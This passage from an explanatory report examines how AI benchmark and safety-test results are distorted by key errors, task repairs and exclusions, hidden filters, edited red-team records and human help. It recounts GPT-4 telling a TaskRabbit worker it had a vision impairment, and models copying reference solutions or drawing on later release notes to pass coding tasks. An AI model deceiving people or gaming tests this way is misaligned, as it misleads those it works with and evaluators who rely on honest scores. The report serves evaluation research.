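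*From Small to Large* (2026), another medical study, lists 107 questions that all twelve tested models missed. Some have obvious defects, such as a reference to a missing figure. The researchers describe them as needing review, not as confirmed errors, because no independent clinician had assessed them. They released the list so that others can review the questions.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

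The FDA recommends checking at least some of the agreements as well as the disagreements against the best available standard for the truth. An evaluator can recheck every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, then use the sample to estimate how often the model and the answer key are both wrong among the unchecked agreements.

In the example with 220 cases, suppose the evaluator checks 50 of the 211 agreements. Each shared error in the sample stands for 211/50, or 4.22, shared errors among all the agreements. If the sample contains e of them, the estimated accuracy is:

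(219 − 4.22e) / 220

The number 219 is the revised count of agreements. The estimate depends heavily on how many of the 7 shared errors happen to be in the sample:

| Shared errors in the sample | Chance | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 97.6% |
| 2 | 31% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 16% | 93.8% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 91.9% or less |

Over many samples, the average estimate would be the true 96.4%. A single sample of 50 could be misleading, though, and about 15% of the time it would miss all 7 shared errors. That probability comes from multiplying the chances that each shared error falls outside the sample:

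161/211 × 160/210 × 159/209 × 158/208 × 157/207 × 156/206 × 155/205 ≈ 0.146

If the evaluator checks 50 of the 211 agreements and finds no shared errors, there could still be ten, since a sample of that size would miss them all about 6% of the time. If there were seven shared errors, checking 73 agreements would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The report should include the sample size and a margin of error with the estimate.

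Evaluators can use their time better by checking a larger share of suspicious agreements, such as those where several other models gave a different answer. To estimate the total number of errors, they then need to weight the errors found in each group by its sampling rate. If they check half of the suspicious agreements and a tenth of the rest, each error they find counts as two in the suspicious group and ten in the other.

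Checkers should not know what the model answered. In the earlier experiments with AI suggestions, people often moved towards the answer they saw. In the ImageNet project, annotators confirmed or adopted GPT-4o's prediction in about half of the difficult cases where it had disagreed with them. Volkov and colleagues take this to mean that the annotators had been wrong, but some of them may have deferred to the model, and the team acknowledges that predictions may nudge annotators.

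Such help also has benefits. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions for each photograph, which reminded them of classes they might have overlooked. An earlier relabelling of ImageNet, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), also relied on predictions from a varied set of models. A team could keep this benefit by showing the suggestions only after people have answered, as in the medical-image study described earlier.

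Even with the model's name hidden, a recheck isn't blind if reviewers see two candidate answers for each disagreement and one for each agreement, because they can easily tell which items are disputed. It's safer to mix the items together and ask reviewers to solve each question before they see any answer.

Rechecking a sample of the agreements does not fix an unreliable resolver, the test or person that settles disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a perfect standard. It reports that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution because it is biased, and that versions that also sample agreements need more research. In the versions it describes, the resolver is an imperfect test, whereas the FDA requires the best available standard. An evaluator who relies on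 one expert's opinion should measure how often a second expert agrees.

If the only aim is to find out which of two models is better, reviewers can save work by checking just the items where the models disagree with each other, regardless of the answer key. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item does not affect the difference in their accuracy. This method measures that difference, but not the accuracy of either model.

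### Should known errors stay in the key?

Evaluators who find an error in the answer key should correct it for future tests so that they don't keep marking correct answers wrong. The revised score may also be a better estimate than the original if most failures come from bad keys and the model and the key rarely give the same wrong answer, as seems likely in the physics audit.

Replacing the old score hides how the evaluator chose which answers to check. To avoid this, the evaluator can publish both scores and state how many failures and passes were reviewed. The evaluator should also rescore other models on the revised key, because a correction that raises one model's score may lower another's. If the evaluator has checked a sample of the answers where the model and the key agree, the report should include the weighted estimate too. The FDA similarly recommends publishing the original table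 of results and, if investigators retest the disagreements, listing the new results separately without changing that table.

In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory infections and subtypes with an established one. They sent only the specimens with conflicting results to another laboratory, which used a third test without knowing the original results. The third test's results matched the new test's in 55 of 86 disagreements (64%). Tai and colleagues reported this but left their main results unchanged, because the third test could also be wrong and they had used it only on disagreements.

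Their decision mattered for rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the test reports together. The established test found these viruses in 188 of the newly collected specimens, and the new test found them in 172 of those, or 91.5%. The third test found them in only 3 of the 16 specimens that the new test had missed, and in 2 of the 5 where only the new test had been positive. If the team had overwritten the established test's results, the new test would have appeared to find 174 of 177 infections, or 98.3%. Readers can calculate the 98.3% from the published counts, but they could not have recovered the original 91.5% if the paper had given only the revised figure.

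## Repairing and excluding benchmark tasks

A benchmark is a shared set of test tasks for comparing models. Many benchmarks now test agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Evaluators can change much more than the answer key in these tests. Rewording an instruction, rebuilding the environment, extending the time limit or removing tasks can change the score even if the agent stays the same.

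### The parts of an agent's task

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building a program or configuring a web server. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes each task as a timed exam with five parts: an instruction, an environment with the necessary software and files, a reference solution, tests that run after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. The agent is a model plus a harness, the software that lets the model use tools.

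The time limit alone can decide the result of a comparison. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in a common harness, Terminus-2. The gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Scores at the standard limit measure what an agent can do in a set time, while scores at the longer limit are closer to measuring what it can do at all. An evaluator who extended the limit without recording the change would therefore be reporting a different ability under the same benchmark name.

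### What the Terminal-Bench repair changed

Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks, which people and language models had reviewed before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with records of earlier runs and with audits by AI agents. Maintainers then approved repairs to 28 tasks and released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1.

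In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. Another 12 had drifted, meaning that they broke when outside software or web content changed. Eight had problems with the environment or its limits. Some tasks had several defects, and many repairs touched more than one part:

| Part changed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 11 |
| Tests | 11 |
| Reference solution | 8 |
| Environment | 7 |
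| Memory limit | 7 |
| Time limit | 4 |
| Number of processors | 2 |

The team ran 19 agents on both versions. The paper's summary reports that accuracy rose by over 10 percentage points, but this describes only the largest gains. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and the line that best fits the results is:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 50% on the old version would score about 54% on the new one. The results for individual tasks are consistent with this, since the average pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose by 13.5 points, which adds 4.2 points to the average across all 89.

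Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored more than 7 points above the fitted line, which implies a gain of roughly 11 or 12 points, and climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

The order of the agents changed little. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Comparing one agent's old score with another's new score is still risky when the scores are close, because the effect of the repair could look like a difference in ability.

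Five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards, often because the old tests had rejected valid solutions.

Pass rates also fell on 10 of the 28 tasks. Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the pass rate on a document-formatting task fell from 53% to 37% because its tests had been accepting wrong answers. Before the repair, a broken environment had left the tests with nothing to compare answers against.

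The AI audit flagged 35 tasks. Maintainers repaired 20 of these and 8 others that the audit had missed. Compared with this final list of repairs, the audit had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall. Because the audit had influenced which tasks were repaired, these figures measure its agreement with the final list, not how well it finds defects independently.

A trial on another benchmark, Harbor-Index, is a better check because people reviewed all 34 randomly chosen tasks, whether or not the AI had flagged them. They confirmed 12 of the AI's 14 flags and found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

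### How excluding tasks moves a score

It is often quicker to exclude a faulty task than to repair it. Suppose an agent solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If an evaluator drops 25 tasks that the agent failed, it has solved 350 of 475, or 73.7%. If the evaluator drops 25 at random, about 17 or 18 of them will be tasks the agent solved, and the score will stay near 70%, usually within a point. In general:

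change in score = d × (p − q) / (1 − d)

Here d is the share of tasks dropped, p is the agent's original score and q is its score on the dropped tasks. Dropping tasks raises an agent's score only if the agent did worse on them than on the whole set.

Excluding tasks can also reverse a ranking, because q differs between agents. Suppose a second agent solves 355 of the 500 tasks, including 15 of the 25 that the first agent failed. It leads 71% to 70% on the full list but trails 71.6% to 73.7% once those 25 are excluded. Even if each exclusion has a good technical reason, the new ranking still depends on which agent's failures led someone to look for faulty tasks.

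### Laboratories that reported shorter lists

OpenAI's announced score for GPT-4.1 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they could not run on OpenAI's computers. The tasks come from real problems in Python software projects. The model edits the code, and hidden tests from the original fix grade its edits. OpenAI disclosed the omission and reported a score of 54.6%, adding that it would be 52.1% if the 23 tasks counted as failures.

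OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) again left out 23 tasks and reported 74.9% for GPT-5. This time it listed every omitted task but did not give the score with those tasks counted as failures. The reported score corresponds to about 357 of 477 tasks, so the score on all 500 would be between 71.5% if GPT-5 failed all 23 and 76.1% if it solved them all.

The announcement describes the reason for omitting the tasks in two ways. According to a footnote, the tasks "could not run", while a chart caption refers to solutions that "did not reliably pass". A task with an unreliable test might still give some information about a model, unlike one that cannot run.

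The omission matters little for comparisons between OpenAI's own models in that announcement, because the same footnote covers all of them. Comparisons with other companies' models are less certain. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to its own tests, notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models.

OpenAI later said scores on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, without mentioning the omitted tasks. If the later score covers all 500 tasks, the rise on that full set could be anywhere from 4.8 to 9.4 points.

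Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks and gives typical reasons, such as tests that need internet access. It says the exclusions change any model's score by at most 3.2 points. The actual change is probably much smaller, since other runs had solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once. For GPT-5 mini, excluding all 16 would have changed a published score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

A dated log on the same page records each new version and whether Epoch AI expected it to affect scores. In February 2026, a major upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and removed older results from its default graph.

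### Audits of the SWE-bench tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks, usually tests that required details missing from the instruction. For example, one test imported a function by a name that did not appear in the instruction.

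This amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the sample by looking at failures, so the result is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks.

The review also found it suspicious that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instruction alone. In one case, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of 731 public tasks.

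Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. According to Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), this estimate is based on an automated review, which put the share at 27.4%, and on human reviewers, who put it at 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark.

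Aggarwal and Hu also tried to measure how overly strict tests affect scores. Two AI judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model then loosened the tests, and they regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Counting those patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 best submissions and change the rank of 28 of them.

These gains are an upper limit, because a looser test can also accept wrong answers. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Many of those they inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a related case.

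Other tests are too lenient. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to write extra tests for patches that had passed on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The reference solution had to pass every new test. The extra tests rejected 34% of the passing patches and lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

Aggarwal and Hu regraded only failures, so they could only raise scores, while Yao and colleagues examined only passes and could only lower them. Neither result is a corrected score. Together they suggest that a team could change a coding benchmark score by ten points or more in either direction, depending on which errors it looks for.

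### Three rounds of repairs to SWE-Bench Pro

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a repair that looked for both kinds of error. It had three rounds:

- **Round 1** repaired 40 environments, some of which contained test files that agents should not have seen.
- **Round 2** used an automated audit, which flagged 387 of the 731 tasks. Engineers revised them and repeated the audit until about 700 tasks passed. All 731 stayed in the set.
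- **Round 3** used AI agents to compare instructions with tests and to examine failed runs, which produced flags on 200 tasks. After engineers had checked every flag and a final review had added edits, 68 of these tasks had repairs, 43 were unchanged and 89 had been discarded.

The final review also covered unflagged tasks. Of the 642 released tasks, 391 received individual repairs and the other 251 changed only through shared grading code. The paper sorts both repairs and discards by type of defect. Most repairs fixed the grading set-up or added a missing requirement to an instruction. The largest group of discards, 33 tasks, had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

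Some exclusions are harder to justify from this account. The team removed 16 tasks after repairing them and counted them under their original flags. Six discarded tasks had no flag that was confirmed on review. Outsiders can question these decisions only because the team published them.

Engineers tested each repaired instruction with a blind re-implementation. Someone who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instruction, and the team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the instruction contains enough information, but it can't show whether the instruction gives too much away, since one that spelled out the whole solution would also pass. The team therefore had a separate rule that instructions must describe the required behaviour, not how the reference solution achieves it.

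Dan and colleagues almost never changed a test to match an instruction, because they thought a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues changed the test more often, because an instruction that states everything the test checks can reveal part of the solution. Both concerns are reasonable, but the repaired task can be easier or harder depending on whether the test or the instruction was changed. A record that lists the task only as "fixed" doesn't show which one was changed.

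Repairs can also favour one agent. The AI company Z.ai had released its own repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a note in five instructions that the agent could not process images. The note may help a text-only model but could hinder one that can process images. Terminal-Bench 2.1 left out changes meant for a particular harness.

The SWE-Bench Pro repairs greatly raised some results and greatly lowered others. No system had solved a task about listing installed applications, because the test expected a name without its ".app" ending and the instruction didn't include this requirement. All five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task once the requirement was added. One model had copied reference solutions from the internet on 351 tasks that it solved. It still solved only 237 of them after the team blocked access to the site hosting the solutions.

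The paper also discloses that, in a comparison of harnesses, the team gave an agent a second attempt if the first timed out or crashed without a pass, but never repeated a pass. This rule can raise a score but not lower it, compared with counting only first attempts. The team applied it to every combination of model and harness, but it probably helped slow agents most.

### A shorter list with published reasons

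Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, filtered the original SWE-Bench Pro instead of repairing it. They wanted to avoid "quietly editing the evaluation set to improve our scores", so they excluded only tasks with published evidence of a defect. Their list, Pro-618, leaves out 113 tasks:

| Reason for exclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Public audit found an unclear or undetermined requirement | 83 |
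| Models from two families judged the task underspecified | 26 |
| Reference solution failed the tests | 3 |
| OpenAI's audit found that the instruction and tests disagreed | 1 |

A separate file gives the reason for each exclusion, so anyone can score another model on the same 618 tasks or put a disputed task back.

The same 27-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on Pro-618, 56.4% on the original 731 tasks and 86.2% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The first two scores are close, so the model could probably solve many of the excluded tasks.

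Excluding tasks cannot by itself explain the V2 score either. The model solved about 412 of the original 731 tasks. Even if it had failed all 89 tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded, removing them would have raised its score only to 64%. The other 22 points must come from the repairs or from differences in how Zhao and colleagues ran the tests, including a different harness. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, but all three could still be reported elsewhere as the model's "SWE-Bench Pro" result.

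### Freezing, filtering, repairing or replacing

Maintainers who find defects have four main choices, and each needs a slightly different record.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main risk | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Old scores remain comparable | Known defects keep affecting scores | Exact versions of all software, and a list of known defects |
| Filter | Unfair tasks stop counting | The remaining tasks may be easier or less varied | Every removed task, the reason, and each agent's result on it |
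| Repair | The benchmark keeps its range of tasks | An edit may reveal the solution or weaken a test | Old and new text, the reason, and how someone checked the edit |
| Replace | Models are less likely to have seen the tasks | New tasks bring new defects, and old scores no longer compare | The date and source of each task, and scores for some agents on both sets |

In every case the record should also include a version number and the full task list. If a score is published with only the benchmark's name, readers can't tell which tasks it covers.

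A benchmark can change even if its task list stays fixed. For example, 12 Terminal-Bench tasks broke because something outside the benchmark changed. Maintainers can prevent some of these failures by storing fixed copies of the software the tasks depend on, but the tasks may become less realistic as that software ages.

Filtering can remove a whole kind of task at once. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks about writing automatic graders, excluded 45 of 267 candidates, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. It excluded 35 of those 37 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. That was a sound reason, but repairing the shared program might have kept those tasks in the benchmark, much as Dan and colleagues fixed shared grading code for every SWE-Bench Pro task.

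A benchmark may be worth replacing if models may have memorised its answers, but the replacement can quickly develop a similar problem, as OpenAI's move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro shows. Defects may appear only when agents are strong enough to find valid solutions that the test writers did not expect, so a new benchmark also needs a budget for maintenance.

If maintainers edit only the tests, they can compare scores before and after the change by grading the same stored patches under both versions, and any difference comes from the edit. If they change the instruction, environment or time limit, the agent may act differently, so they need new runs, and scores vary by chance between runs. Dan and colleagues put the standard error of a single run through their 642 tasks at 0.6 to 1.4 points, so a one-point change after a repair may be due to chance.

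## Filtered outputs, edited red-team records and human help in safety tests

People can change the result of a safety test while it runs or when they read the transcripts afterwards, even if the list of tasks stays fixed. The effect depends on the kind of test. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, so a pass is the worrying outcome. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour being tested for.

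Someone who helps an agent past a hard step may make it look more dangerous than it is, while someone who adds a filter or discards an alarming run may make it look safer.

### The model and the system around it

Most people use a model as part of a larger system. The developer may add a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and filters that block some requests or answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts the system prompt and the other settings as part of the system under test. By that definition, an engineer who adds a line to the prompt halfway through a test is then testing a different system.

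Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks on a model with no filter and 200 succeed. An engineer then builds a filter and adjusts it until it stops 90% of the successful attacks. When the team repeats the same 1,000 attacks, only 20 succeed, so it reports a 2% success rate. Attackers later invent 1,000 new attacks, of which 200 would work on the model alone. The filter stops 40% of those 200 and the other 120 get through, so the success rate for new attacks is 12%, six times the reported figure.

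The 20% rate is for the model alone, which matters if the developer releases the model for download or sells access without the filter. The 2% rate measures the system's defence against attacks its makers have already seen, and the 12% rate is closer to what will happen once the product is in use. If nobody recorded the filter, a reader would probably take 2% as the model's own rate and conclude that its training had worked well.

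The team could have avoided this by setting some attacks aside before anyone built the filter. If 12 of 100 unseen attacks succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 20%, which is imprecise but clearly above 2%. The team should also check how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found only three that also measured usefulness.

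Evaluators sometimes remove filters on purpose to find out what a model can do. In some of its cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disables some safety filters and gives agents access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Results from such tests may describe the model correctly but overstate the risk from the filtered product. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had access to both the final model and a version it calls "railfree". A report on such an evaluation needs to state which version produced each result.

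Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, found that some of its prompts were inconsistent. In a test where agents exploit known software flaws, the old prompt didn't allow agents to look up any further information about the flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. The new prompt allows this and says that reaching the goal without using the specified flaw counts as a failure. CAISI published both wordings, so readers can see that the rules for agents changed.

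CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a preferred setting. People who compared the scores were therefore comparing models tested under different conditions, though nobody had concealed anything.

### The 2022 dispute over GPT-3's answers

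There is little public evidence of secret filters or hand-written patches, and one prominent accusation turned out to be mistaken. In January 2022, the economist Gary Smith reported that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, gave absurd answers to simple questions. Smith had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with eyes closed, and only one answer was a clear no. In March, Smith asked twice more and got the same sensible answer both times.

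In Mind Matters (2022), Smith cited an OpenAI document reporting that about 40 contractors had labelled data for a version of GPT-3, and concluded that these contractors were cleaning up the model's answers by hand. Further evidence was that GPT-3 answered several questions evasively on 18 March but directly the next day. It still answered a slightly reworded question evasively, as one would expect if someone had fixed only the answer to the original wording.

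The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the claim in a blog post, *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022). OpenAI denied it, telling the reporter Katyanna Quach that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Quach wrote that the contractors had produced a dataset for training the model and, as far as Quach could tell, had no ongoing role editing its replies. Smith accepted that the accusation was wrong. Gelman added a postscript calling the post misleading and changed its title, but quoted the old title so readers could see the correction.

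A commenter suggested that Smith had mistaken random variation for human correction. GPT-3 chose its words partly at random, so it could answer the same question differently each time. The commenter repeatedly asked it whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, a question whose answer Smith thought someone had corrected overnight. Most replies recommended the match, but one accepted either.

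Chance could easily explain the overnight changes, since Smith's examples show one answer per day. It explains the changes since January less well. Smith had received eight silly answers to a question about a meaningless correlation, and in March got the same sensible reply every time. A model update would explain this better, and Gelman mentioned an unannounced one as a possibility. In that case, the contractors' work might have improved the answers through training, without anyone writing replies to Smith's questions.

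*My Bet*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more useful check for hand-written patches. Its author gave a newer version of GPT-3 questions that an earlier model had failed, along with a similar new question for each. If OpenAI had patched only the published questions, the model should have done worse on the new ones, but the author found no sign of this. Asking each question many times would strengthen the check, because a single correct answer might be luck.

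OpenAI denied that people edited the model's answers, but its denial did not specify which version of the model Smith had used on each date. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that OpenAI publish a log of updates and a list of any manually corrected questions. A dated log could have resolved much of the dispute without revealing how the model worked.

### Mistakes and missing attempts in red-team records

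In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of transcripts in which people tried to get harmful answers from its models. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, reproduces one where the user asked how to make an incendiary weapon and the model replied with a list of steps. The transcript had a rating of 1, which Liu interprets as "rarely harmful" on a scale where 4 is severely harmful. A developer who trained a model on that rating would teach it that the answer was acceptable.

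Liu found the record with an automated tool for detecting label errors. The example shows that the published data contained at least one doubtful rating, but not how common such ratings were. The model's steps are muddled, so the rater may have given a low rating because they seemed useless. Liu's simplified version of the record gives no reason for the rating.

People can also distort the attack success rate by tidying the red-team records. Suppose a team makes 200 attempts and 20 succeed, a rate of 10%. Deleting 40 failed attempts because they are uninteresting raises the rate to 12.5%. If the team instead keeps all the failures but merges eight nearly identical successes into one, it has 13 successes in 193 attempts, or 6.7%. Either edit would be reasonable for training data, where variety matters, but the edited set can no longer be used to estimate how often attacks succeed.

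The number of attempts at each request matters for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success on a single attempt from success when a method generates several answers and keeps the one most likely to count as a success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. A file that keeps only the successful attempt would make a rare failure by the model look like something it does every time.

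Rewording a transcript causes the same problem as editing an answer after someone has labelled it. If an editor corrects the spelling in a request or cuts a long exchange to its last two messages, the stored request is no longer the one the model answered, and another team may fail to reproduce the result. Editors who must remove dangerous instructions can mark each cut and keep the original under restricted access. It is not known how often red-teamers reword transcripts without marking the changes.

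### Disagreement over what counts as a successful attack

Reviewers who change a red-team verdict may be applying a different definition of harm. Wan and colleagues tested how much the definition matters by giving the same answers to eight automated evaluators of a kind common in published research. The answers came from Meta's language models Llama-2 and Llama-3 when attacked with 520 harmful requests. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand, using written guidelines. The table compares those labels with the results from two of the evaluators.

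| Who or what judged the answers | Attack success rate, Llama-2 | Attack success rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 looks like the safer model with the HarmBench classifier and the more dangerous one with OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels show little difference. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. The OpenAI Moderation gap is unlikely to be, but much of it comes from mistakes. The tool flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers that the annotator had not counted, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

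All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered successful attacks. A reviewer who decided only those 112 cases could produce an overall acceptance rate from 1.0% to 11.7%.

Evaluators can also change the reported success rate by moving the cut-off. One of the automated judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Someone who chose the stricter cut-off after seeing the scores could lower the reported rate by more than two thirds without editing any transcripts.

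Some disagreements have no obvious right answer. Llama-3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues explain that a judge can assess whether the model did what the user requested or whether its answer could cause harm. Their annotator counted steps for building a weapon as a success if they looked usable, even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Under this rule, the muddled weapon instructions in Anthropic's data would probably count as harmful.

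Of the 76 papers in the review, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Others borrowed a definition or left the matter to the automated evaluator. Readers of those 23 papers would find it hard to tell whether someone who changed a verdict had fixed a mistake or changed the standard.

Wan and colleagues used one annotator and two older models, so their labels are a point of comparison rather than ground truth. *GuidedBench* (2025) reported closer agreement. Two experts independently labelled the same 700 attack results and agreed on 93.4% of them, and three language models acting as judges agreed with the individual experts 88.5% to 97.1% of the time.

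These are raw agreement rates, which are less informative when successful attacks are rare. In Wan and colleagues' sample, a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the annotator 95.4% of the time. A larger share of the attacks in *GuidedBench* may have succeeded, which would make its agreement figures more informative. Either way, a team can store every judge's verdict and report the rate under more than one definition. Liu makes a similar suggestion for training labels: if four of six reviewers call an answer toxic, the label can be recorded as 67% instead of yes.

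### The GPT-4 test with a TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether it could act independently. One test became famous because GPT-4 told a person hired through the website TaskRabbit that it was not a robot. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) repeated the short version of the story that circulated at the time. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later gave a much fuller account of what people did during the test.

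GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The table compares the two accounts.

| Part of the test | Short version | ARC Evals' full account |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | GPT-4 goes to TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA | The prompt told GPT-4 to hire a person, and supplied an account, a false name and a debit card |
| Using the website | Not described | A researcher did the typing and clicking at GPT-4's command, and was forgiving when commands were unclear |
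| Asking for more help | Not described | GPT-4 planned to pass a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced this with a hint that the worker could solve it |
| The false statement | GPT-4 claims to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 wrote this itself |
| The outcome | The worker supplies the answer | The CAPTCHA expired before GPT-4 could use the answer, and the researcher ended the test |

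Without the researcher's hint, the worker might not have asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. The worker had already finished the original job, which was to create an account on a service that solves CAPTCHAs, but GPT-4 got another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. After the hint, it went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and then asked the question.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that when GPT-4 made its mistake, a fair researcher would have stopped and started another run. This is a reasonable objection to treating the test as proof that GPT-4 could carry out the plan alone. But a researcher who dropped the first run and reported only the second would also have needed to record that, because otherwise nobody would have known about the mistake.

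ARC Evals explains that it allowed people to help when the agent got stuck for apparently trivial reasons, because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what current models could do. Giving this help is sensible if the report describes it. With the full account, the test is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when a person questioned it, since nobody wrote the lie or told it to make one up. But the false name in the prompt may have encouraged it to hide what it was. One run can't show how often GPT-4 would lie, and this one didn't show that the model could get through the login without help.

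Even a little help can greatly change a capability result. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps in a five-step task, but only a 10% chance of completing the remaining one. It finishes the whole task 6.6% of the time, or 65.6% of the time if a person always does the hard step for it. Recording which step the person helped with matters more than recording how long the help took, because a ten-second hint can remove the main obstacle.

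The full account uses different colours for text written by the model, the researcher and the software that ran the test, and marks where account details were removed. ARC Evals also changed its method for a later report, in which people altered an agent's behaviour only to get past a refusal and did not help when it got stuck. Getting past refusals still changes the result, but it suits a test of what a model could do if its safety training failed.

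### Repeating runs that seem to have broken

Agent tests can fail because a server crashes or a tool is missing, and repeating those runs is often sensible. But the results become biased if someone checks for technical faults only in runs with an unwelcome outcome.

For example, suppose a model behaves unsafely in 100 of 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 10%. An evaluator decides that technical faults caused half of those failures and repeats those 50 runs once. If the equipment was in fact working properly, about 10% of the repeats, or 5 runs, will also fail. The evaluator then counts about 55 failures and reports a rate of about 5.5%, although the true rate is 10%.

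But perhaps the evaluator was right and all 50 runs had broken. The model then failed in 50 of the 950 sound runs, a true rate of 5.3%. About 5 of the 50 repeats will still count as failures, because some will break again and others will show real unsafe behaviour. The reported rate is again 5.5%, but now it is nearly correct. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs a list of the repeated runs with evidence of each fault.

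Rerunning failed attempts in a capability test can make a model look more dangerous, because it gets extra chances to complete the task. Agents got such chances under the retry rule in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison.

Evaluators can avoid selecting runs by their outcome if they define a fault before the test and search every run for it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a small program that searches the output of an agent's tools for error messages about missing commands. The program can find a missing tool in a successful run as easily as in a failed one. If the fault probably affected the outcome, evaluators can repeat the run, whether it passed or failed, and keep both results.

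### How METR treats cheating

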